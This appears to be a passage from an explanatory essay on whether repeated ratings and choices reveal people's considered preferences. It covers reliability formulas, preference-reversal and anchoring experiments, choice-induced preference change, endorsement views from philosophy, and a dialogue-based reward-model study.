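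That is probably too low. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, the total would also be 147, so the better estimate is 37, or 1.6%. Either way, lasting change was rare. But nobody could pick out the people who had changed, because about three-quarters of the 147 would have given the same pattern of answers by chance.

The exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, which showed some lasting change during a period when leading politicians were shifting on gay marriage. On a few subjects, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under changed for good. The question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, which reached 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of the change of president in 2009. The wording had stayed the same, but people were now judging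 a different administration. Similarly, it would be a mistake to average someone's ratings of an app from before and after a major update.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an error, such as a misread question, from a real change of opinion that soon wears off, such as one caused by a bad week. So the results are good evidence that most changes do not last, but weaker evidence that they are random. The method also misses any shift that moves everyone equally in one direction. It is also unclear what to conclude from a small amount of change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers in this area have disagreed because they focused on whether people change rather than how much.

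### Why it takes three ratings

Two rounds of answers can show that people are inconsistent, but not why. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives two examples of this from a 1980 survey, a question about relations with Russia and one about government services. Only about half of the people interviewed gave the same answer to each question six months later, and around 30% could have matched by chance. Zaller and Feldman note that nobody could tell from those two interviews how much of the difference was systematic change and how much was random.

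The problem is one of too many unknowns. Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rounds as a correlation, which is 1 when the ratings line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Both error and real change reduce it. If reliability is the same in both rounds, then:

correlation = reliability × stability

where stability is the correlation between the true scores at the two times. A correlation of 0.72 could mean that the preferences never changed and reliability was 0.72. It could also mean that reliability was 0.9 and stability was 0.8, or that people made no errors and their preferences had shifted a good deal.

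In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third round can separate random error from real change, and Alwin sets out the derivation. Real change accumulates over time, so answers in the first and third rounds should differ more from each other than either set does from the second. Error does not accumulate, so a comparison of any two rounds involves only the errors in those two, however long the gap between them.

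Call the reliability ρ (rho), and the stabilities from the first round to the second and from the second to the third s₁₂ and s₂₃. The three correlations are then:

r₁₂ = ρ·s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ·s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ·s₁₂·s₂₃

The third equation multiplies the two stabilities because Heise assumed that a person's next position depends only on their current one. Under this assumption, someone who liked a film in round one but dislikes it in round two is no more likely to like it in round three than anyone else who dislikes it in round two.

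Multiplying the first two equations gives ρ²·s₁₂·s₂₃. Dividing that by the third leaves ρ by itself:

reliability = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃

Stability from the first round to the third is what remains of r₁₃ after dividing by the reliability:

stability = r₁₃² / (r₁₂·r₂₃)

If all three correlations are equal, at 0.3 for example, the formulas give a reliability of 0.3 and a stability of 1. Converse found roughly this pattern, in which old answers predict as well as recent ones, so the formulas would treat all the inconsistency in such data as error, as Achen did. But they would give the same result for a public in which 30% had firm opinions and 70% tossed coins. The formulas separate error from lasting change, but they don't show whether the people making the errors had a preference to begin with.

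### What the formulas give for film ratings

In 2009 Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver reported a study in which 118 people rated 100 films three times. The first and second rounds correlated at 0.8986, the second and third at 0.9028, and the first and third at 0.8783. So:

reliability = 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783 = 0.924

stability = 0.8783² / (0.8986 × 0.9028) = 0.951

About 92% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in how much people liked the films, and about 8% was error. People's preferences were very steady. Taken alone, the correlation of 0.878 between the first and third rounds would make their tastes seem to have changed more than they did.

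Averaging brings little benefit when ratings are this reliable. If nobody's tastes had changed, the average of three ratings would have had a reliability of 0.973, compared with 0.924 for a single rating. Averaging three answers to a survey question with a reliability of 0.3 would raise the reliability to 0.56, a much larger gain, but nearly half the variation would still be error.

The figure of 0.924 describes the whole group and may not hold for any one member. In principle, a researcher could calculate one person's reliability by correlating that person's ratings across the 100 films, but the result might not mean much. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, estimates from three rounds can differ greatly between samples, especially when preferences are changing quickly. This is a serious limitation because researchers would most want to separate change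 from error when preferences are changing quickly.

People's ratings varied most for films they gave two or three stars out of five, and least for films at the extremes. Strong opinions may be more settled, but the scale itself could also produce some of this pattern. Someone who would normally give a film five stars can only err downwards, while someone who would give it three can err in either direction. Achen noticed the same problem with survey answers such as "strongly agree".

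These errors limit how accurately any system can predict ratings. Amatriain and his colleagues measured the typical gap between two ratings of the same film by the same person and got figures from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars. They used the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. Each gap contains the error from two ratings, but a system that predicted a person's true score exactly would miss by the error from only one. If none of the gap came from real changes in taste, the smallest typical miss a system could achieve is the gap divided by √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. A system that came closer than this on the ratings used to train it would have fitted some of the errors along with the preferences.

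### Repeated listening

People rarely rate the same film three times unless asked, but they often play the same song dozens of times. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, a 2025 study by the music streaming company Deezer, uses these repeats to estimate how reliable each play or skip is. A skip usually means that the listener left the song within 30 seconds.

The researchers sort plays by how many times the person has played the song and how long ago they last heard it. For each combination, they estimate the probability that the person will listen instead of skipping, and how certain that estimate is. People behave very predictably when they replay a song for the ninth time after a one-day gap, but less so on their fortieth play after a long gap. The company then gave more weight to plays and skips from the predictable combinations, which improved its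 recommendations on two datasets.

The approach resembles Heise's because it gives more weight to feedback treated as more reliable. But a combination can also count as uncertain just because few people have reached it. Few listeners return to a song for a fortieth time after months away, and those who do may be unusually attached to it.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that preferences stay fixed over repeated choices. The chance that a listener replays a song rises until about the tenth play and then slowly falls, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity followed by boredom. Someone who happily plays a song ten times and skips it on the thirtieth has probably grown tired of it, and averaging the plays and skips would hide that change.

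### What happens when the assumptions fail

Heise's formulas assume that reliability is the same in every round. This may not be true if people are still learning to use the scale in the first round, or are bored by the third. Suppose that tastes do not change at all, but that reliability is 0.8 in the first round and 0.9 in the other two. The formulas would give a stability of 0.94, and a researcher would report a small shift in taste that had not happened. If reliability were instead 0.8 in the middle round and 0.9 in the other two, the formulas would give a stability of 1.125, which is impossible and would at least alert the researcher to a problem.

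This affects the estimate of reliability less. Alwin explains that r₁₂·r₂₃/r₁₃ still gives the correct reliability for the middle round when reliability differs in the other two. A researcher who cares mainly about how noisy the ratings are therefore doesn't need to assume equal reliability, provided they apply the result only to the middle round.

The formulas also assume that people do not remember their earlier answers. If a group's tastes are fixed and its ratings have a true reliability of 0.8, all three correlations should be 0.8. But if people half-remember their last rating and repeat it, the correlations between neighbouring rounds might rise to 0.85, while the correlation between the first and third rounds stays at 0.8. The formulas would then give a reliability of 0.90 and a stability of 0.89. The ratings would look more precise than they are, and the fixed tastes would seem to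 have drifted.

Alwin reports that estimates of reliability tend to be higher when the rounds are close together, which suggests that memory contributes to them. Waiting longer between rounds helps reduce this effect. Errors can also fail to be independent for other reasons. A low mood that lasts for two rounds will lower both sets of ratings, and a system that shows people its own prediction each time they re-rate might do the same.

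The assumption about how change happens is harder to check. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) found this in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, where they used a citation index to count the articles that each of 240 chemists published in each year from 1965 to 1968. A four-round version of Heise's model fitted the counts very well, with estimates of about 0.64 for reliability and about 0.95 for year-to-year stability.

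If that were right, more than a third of the variation in the counts would have come from mistakes in the index. Hargens and colleagues found this implausible, so they recounted the 1967 articles using a different index. The two sets of counts agreed closely, which pointed to a reliability of about 0.94. The chemists' underlying tendency to publish was steady, but their output really did vary from year to year, and the model had treated that variation as error.

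Preferences could easily behave in the same way. A person might have a steady liking for takeaway food but want it more on days when they are tired. Heise's formulas would count the higher ratings on tired days as noise, although the person meant them. Three ratings spread over time cannot distinguish such a passing state from random error. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* also shows that minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can seriously bias the estimates.

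The study of chemists also suggests a remedy, which is to measure the same thing twice on the same occasion. A researcher could ask Ana to score the advice and, a little later in the same session, ask how likely she would be to recommend it to a friend. If both answers were low, carelessness would be a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because the two answers might share a source of error. The chemists' data would have fitted equally well if both indexes contained the same errors, and Hargens and colleagues rejected that explanation only because they could think of no way for it to happen.

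### A steady impulse passes as a true score

The more basic objection, which would remain even if every assumption held, is that this theory defines a person's "true" score as simply the average of what they would say. By that standard, the smoker's nightly rating of nine out of ten is his true score, and averaging his ratings would only confirm a craving he wishes he did not have.

Alwin makes the general point that measurements can be reliable without being valid, meaning they can be consistent without measuring what the researcher had in mind. Consistent habits of answering also count towards reliability. For example, some people give high scores to everything, which makes their ratings more predictable without revealing anything about what they value.

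Collecting more ratings would not make the average a measure of considered preference. If a food delivery app asks people to rate restaurants only at seven in the evening, when they are hungry, each new rating brings the average closer to their hungry opinion. Asking at random times would give a fairer summary of their moods, because the average would blend their hungry and well-fed opinions in proportion to how often the app asked them in each state. But if someone is tempted on five evenings out of seven, their average would still lean towards the temptation, and their judgments on the two evenings when they thought it over would count as error.

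## The view that asking and choosing create preferences

Averaging someone's ratings makes sense only if the ratings vary around an existing preference. Converse suspected that many survey respondents had no opinion. Some psychologists go further and argue that even people who care about a question and answer it carefully often work out their preference only when asked. On this view, a longitudinal record is a series of answers that people put together on the spot, partly from whatever the question drew their attention to.

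### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play from each of 12 such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave detailed results for six of the pairs, which shared no bets. Across those six, 127 of the 173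 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless mistakes should go both ways. In 42.5% of cases a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite happened in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried a model in which each student had a fixed ranking and sometimes misreported it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No combination of rankings and error rates could have produced their results.

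They concluded that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. For the long shot, they start at $16 and usually don't reduce it enough. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. One student said his assessment of a bet had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

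In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. They made each choice and set each price three times. In the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six students still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and five more sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student, along with his prices. One bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and the other gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

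Averaging the prices for the riskier bet gives 567 but does not resolve the contradiction. Further rounds would probably have made a researcher more confident both that the participant preferred the safer bet and that he valued the riskier one more.

Such a person could lose money indefinitely. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and have no bet, and the trades could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this scheme. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may have given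 in, since the interviewer pressed harder the longer they resisted.

### Attempts to remove the reversal

These results threatened the economic theory of choice, which assumes that a person's ranking of two options does not depend on how someone asks about them. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), they based their design on 13 possible flaws in the earlier research. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even after Grether and Plott added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions. Other economists raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front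 of the participants. He saw somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number.

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. In a story he quotes, one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the research on preferences best fit the third umpire's view. He had in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The claim is presumably weaker for familiar things, such as a person's usual breakfast.

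Later experiments supported the explanation based on starting points. Slovic reports that nearly two-thirds of reversals in one study came from overpricing the long shot, meaning that people priced the bet above the amount of cash they would have accepted in a direct choice between the two. In another study, researchers replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to convert into a price. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

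The same thing happens with delayed rewards. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked how much immediate cash they would accept in place of each payment, 75% put a higher value on the later one. The same people looked impatient when choosing and patient when pricing, although the delays had not changed. This matters for the view that advance choices should be trusted, because a researcher who collected prices in advance and choices on the day could find a switch that temptation did not cause.

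### Arbitrary starting points, orderly answers

Even when the format stays the same, an irrelevant number can affect a person's answers. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported an experiment with 55 business students. The students looked at six products and wrote down whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy one of the products. Their average answers for four of them were:

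| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth of students | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low numbers. Both groups, however, offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Anyone who saw only one row of the table would have little reason to doubt that these students knew what the products were worth to them.

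Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25 and she happens to say yes to the average wine at that price, she then has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers will agree with a first answer that could easily have been no.

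The researchers next used something with no market price, because a student might half-remember what a keyboard costs. They played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then went through nine rounds, naming the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. People sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, averaging 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths. But those who had started with the 50-cent question asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had started with the 10-cent question. This gap did not noticeably narrow over the nine rounds.

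The first number people considered also continued to affect their answers after they had seen others. In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different but similarly unpleasant noises. One group considered hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same payments in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three figures. The group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that had started at 90 cents asked for 63, even though the most recent figure should have had the opposite effect.

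The three-round formulas for separating error from lasting change would not detect that a first answer was arbitrary. People who stick to such an answer give consistent ratings, so their preferences would come out as reliable and stable.

In another of the experiments, 90 students set prices for longer noises after seeing a figure taken from their social security number, then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The figure changed their prices but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise, which is an important limit to these results. The students seemed to know roughly how unpleasant the noise was, but not what price to put on it. This is a reason to trust the order of a person's scores more than their level. Ana's 70 for the chatbot's advice, for example, is more informative when compared with her scores for other answers.

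People may sometimes not even know whether they like or dislike something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec present three studies in which people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Discovering a preference through practice

Plott drew a different conclusion from the research on reversals. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed that people behave inconsistently when a task is new to them, but have underlying preferences that practice and feedback bring out. Under this discovered preference hypothesis, the reversals would be mistakes caused by inexperience.

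Market experiments give this some support. Slovic acknowledges that two research teams finally eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Grether and Cox reported one of these experiments in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, but cite several experiments in which people's choices became more consistent as they gained experience.

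*Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people chose among fictitious goods. The experimenters decided in advance how much each good was worth to each participant, and participants began with only guesses about these values. They eventually learned most of the values but not all, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. This shows that people can discover preferences that already exist, but these existed because the experimenters had assigned them. Participants also tried fewer new goods over time. Choices can therefore become stable because a person has stopped experimenting, and someone who orders the same dish for years may never have tasted the one they would like best.

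Ratings could become steadier over a long series under either Plott's hypothesis or the construction view. If Plott is right, they become steadier because people learn what they like, so the ratings should end up in the same place wherever they began. If people construct their preferences, the ratings may become steadier because people remember their earlier answers and stay close to them. Their final ratings would then depend on where they started, and could move again if the format changed.

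If someone rates a podcast 20 times and the last few scores are all close to 62, they may have discovered a preference they already had or constructed one through rating. To distinguish these accounts, a researcher could show half the listeners a score of 20 before their first rating and the other half a score of 80. It would be evidence for discovery if both groups ended up near 62, and for construction if they ended up at 50 and 74.

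The experiments with unpleasant noises were tests of this kind, and the groups did not converge. But the nine rounds took only about 25 minutes, so they can't rule out slower learning. Ariely and colleagues also ran an auction version in which groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids moved closer together within each group, but groups that had started with a low figure did not converge with those that had started with a high one. They earned an average of 8 and 59 cents per noise, respectively. People can therefore come to agree, and appear to have learned something, while settling on an arbitrary value.

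This also makes it harder to interpret the markets that eliminated reversals. A student who keeps losing points can protect himself by lowering his price for the riskier bet or by starting to choose it. Either change would make his answers consistent, so consistency alone does not show that he has found a preference he had all along. The case for construction is strongest for prices and numerical scores that people have rarely had to give. Discovery is more plausible for things like food and music, which people can try repeatedly, with clear feedback each time.

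Even if people construct a preference when asked, it can still be a considered one, because a considered preference need not have existed beforehand. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers who survey people about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping people build a view they can defend.

If asking helps create preferences, the person asking has more responsibility. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who leave a decision to the patient. If the doctor's description of the options helps form what the patient wants, the doctor still influences the decision, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Someone who designs a rating screen is in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

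### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

If answering a question can fix a preference, making a choice might too. The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this in 1956, using a design that researchers call the free-choice paradigm. As Sharot (2010) describes it, people rated a set of items, chose between two they valued similarly, and rated the items again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading".

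The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Someone who has just turned down a poster may be uncomfortable thinking about its good points, so they come to like it less. Experimenters replicated Brehm's result many times over the next fifty years.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, as long as ratings are slightly noisy and choices at least partly reflect what people already like.

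For example, suppose 400 people rate posters A and B on a ten-point scale. Half of them have a true liking of 7 for A and 5 for B, and the other half have the reverse. These preferences never change, but each rating is one point too high or too low, with equal probability.

1. **First rating.** People give both posters a 6 if they happen to underrate their favourite and overrate the other. There is a one-in-four chance of this, so about 100 people do it.
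2. **Choice.** The experimenter wants a close decision and therefore selects these 100 people. Each of them chooses the poster they really prefer.
3. **Second rating.** The errors are new this time. The chosen poster gets a 6 or an 8, which averages 7, and the rejected one gets a 4 or a 6, which averages 5.

On average, the chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point. People liked the posters exactly as much as before, even though choosing seems to have changed their tastes. The first ratings didn't show that each person already preferred one poster, but the choice did. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, half would have picked the poster that later rose and half the one that later fell, so the average spreading would have been zero.

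Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The experimenters picked three items that the child or monkey seemed to like equally, such as stickers for the children. The child chose between two of them, then between the rejected one and the third. The experimenters reasoned that if choosing had no effect on liking, children should pick the rejected item half the time, but they picked it only 37% of the time.

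But the right comparison is about a third, not half. A child with even slight preferences among items A, B and C could rank them in six orders. Once the child has chosen A over B, the likely orders are ABC, ACB and CAB, and only ABC puts B ahead of C. A child whose preferences never changed would therefore pick B over C about a third of the time, which is close to what happened.

To check their argument with adults, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, some before the second ranking and others after it. The students who chose last also showed spreading, although they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it. In the poster example, too, the ratings would spread by two points whether people chose before or after the second rating.

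Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that spreading must occur under these conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof was wrong but recovered part of the result. Noisy ratings therefore do not guarantee spreading. However, the poster example and the experiment with art prints do not depend on the proof, and they are enough to show that spreading is weak evidence of a change in liking.

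### What remains after correcting for the artefact

Researchers then looked for an effect that Chen and Risen's argument could not explain. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them, and rate them again immediately and two and a half to three years later. The choices had changed people's ratings both times, and the researchers concluded that people's initial preferences could not account for this.

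*Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that ratings did not change when a computer told people which destination to choose. That comparison alone would not show that choosing changes preferences. A computer's instruction gives no information about what a person already likes, so Chen and Risen's argument would also predict no spreading.

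Experiments on "choice blindness" provide a cleaner test. People choose between two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected as though they had picked it. Many do not notice. Johansson (2013) found that people later chose these rejected faces more often and rated them higher. If the first choice had merely revealed an existing preference, their opinion of the rejected faces should not have improved. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have been enough to make people like it more.

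Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of studies that used versions of Brehm's design without the artefact, and concluded in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) that choosing does change preferences. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) describes a large preregistered online experiment in which people made risky decisions with real incentives. The experiment found no support for the idea that merely choosing an option makes people favour it. These findings are compatible if choosing affects how much people like a face or a holiday destination but has little effect on how they weigh up a gamble.

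A longitudinal record that mixes choices with ratings is therefore hard to interpret. If Ben rates two snacks equally, picks the chocolate, and rates it higher a week later, his choice may have revealed a slight preference he already had or helped create one. A researcher could estimate the average effect of choosing by asking other people to rate the snacks twice before they chose, as Chen and Risen did, but this would not show which explanation was true of Ben. Waiting to see whether his preference lasted would not help much either, since people in Sharot's study still showed the effects of their hypothetical choices up to three years later.

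## The view that people must say which judgments they stand by

According to the fourth view, a judgment expresses a considered preference only if the person looks at it and endorses it. The smoker's nightly ratings do not include this endorsement, so another year of them would not show whether he wants to be a smoker. A researcher who wants to know which of someone's conflicting answers to trust therefore has to ask that person.

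On this view, timing and averages still have some use. A choice someone makes in advance, or a rating they repeat every week, may be good evidence of what they would endorse, but that remains a guess until they confirm it.

### Frankfurt on desires and Rawls on conditions

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He separated first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. Two addicts might crave the same drug equally and take it equally often, so we could not tell them apart from a record of their drug use. But one might hate his craving and want to act on a different desire, while the other is content with his and would try to restore it if it faded.

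For Frankfurt, a person endorses a desire only if they want it to be the one that moves them to act. Wanting to have the desire is not enough. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, to understand them better, but who has no wish to take the drug. The smoker does not want his craving to move him to act.

But a second-order desire is still a desire, and in 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why it should have special authority. A second-order desire can also be momentary, like the smoker's defence of cigarettes at a party.

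John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) suggests a partial answer. Rawls was writing about judgments of justice, and he counted one as considered only if the person made it in conditions favourable to judging well, where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. By this standard, the smoker's remarks at the party count for less than what he says on a quiet morning. In Rawls's method, people then compare their considered judgments with general principles and revise either the principles or the judgments until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

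Some experimenters have tried something similar by showing people their own conflicting answers and asking which to keep. Most have used gambles, but others have let people revise choices between payments on different dates or re-rate an AI model's answers.

### Savage's error

The statistician Leonard Savage was an early subject of this kind of test, and he ran it on himself. The economist Maurice Allais had devised a pair of choices between gambles, which Savage set out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

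| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C, which his own theory ruled out. One of its axioms implies that a result two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Economists call a closely related rule the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Once Savage saw this, he switched to C, and he wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

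Savage had a theory to defend, so Rawls might have discounted his verdict. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave the problem to people with less at stake. In their first experiment, people made their choices, read an argument against them, and could then change their minds, but few did. In the second, people read arguments for both sides and rated how convincing each was before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom higher, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. It is hard to say whether the rating or the choice was their endorsement.

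### How often people revise

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, left out the arguments and showed people only their own answers. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between retirement investments, and presented the same choices in several ways. One screen, for example, showed a plan as a coin flip that led either to $150,000 a year or to a second flip between $108,000 and $52,000. Another screen showed the same plan as a single draw, with a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of each smaller amount. A student who preferred the plan to a riskier one on the first screen, but not on the second, gave inconsistent answers.

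Students then saw both answers on one screen and were asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They could change either answer, both or neither. They went through all their conflicts twice, and 237 students came back two to four weeks later to repeat the whole exercise.

These 237 students made their answers consistent in 46% of the conflicts they saw and left most of the others in place. When they left a conflict, they said 57% of the time that the two situations really were different, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good. But over several rounds of revision, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session.

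Students also revised towards riskier investments on average, though their taste for risk may not have changed. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each answer combined a student's taste for risk with random error. They found no clear change in the taste, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. On this reading, most students had favoured the riskier options from the start, and some of their cautious answers had been mistakes.

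The students' reasons for revising are harder to interpret. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In 38% they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency, since both follow from thinking the choice through. But the two reasons have different implications for someone reading a longitudinal record. Students who reported a mistake were saying that their earlier answer was wrong when they gave it. The second reason fits the view that asking creates preferences, and the earlier answer may or may not have been right at the time.

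In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, whether they endorsed six general rules before they chose anything. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine their choices between gambles, with real money at stake, or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted each sensible rule, but only about 10% accepted its deliberately unappealing opposite, such as preferring C to A in the same case.

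Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to lead them to break the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance). Participants next saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were. A later online version with 500 people used only the independence axiom and its opposite.

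| Rule that people had broken | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a sensible rule usually did so in favor of the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Some of the conflicts that people left unresolved may be deliberate exceptions to a rule they accept in general, but tiredness probably explains others. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

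Researchers still disagree about how many violations are mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let people revise both rules and gambles. Of the violations they could interpret clearly, they classed about 70% as intentional and 30% as mistakes.

Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, intervened less. People made 25 risky choices, made them all again, and could then revise some of them, without being told of any rule. Benjamin and colleagues report that the revisions made people's choices more consistent. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. This probably understates the effect, because people could revise only some of their choices.

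Practice may achieve part of this even when no one asks people to reconsider. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose repeatedly from the same menus, and by the fifth time the vast majority made at most one choice that did not fit a consistent ranking.

### Building a reward model from a conversation

People can only endorse or reject answers they have already given, and they may not have one for an unfamiliar question. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps a person work out a standard through dialogue, then turns the conversation into a reward model for that person alone.

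In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm where four agents each owned an orchard. One agent went around picking apples, and people had to say whether it was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few varied examples. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on, along with others they might consider, such as whether the agent cleared away rubbish first. The person explained why each feature did or did not matter. Seven of the 21 then went back over the examples because their idea of respect had changed.

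The system next looked for the case it was least sure about. It calculated:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the model gave "respectful" a probability of 0.9 and "disrespectful" 0.1, its uncertainty would be 0.2. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty would be 0.9, and the system would ask about that case first. Finally, the language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge new scenes.

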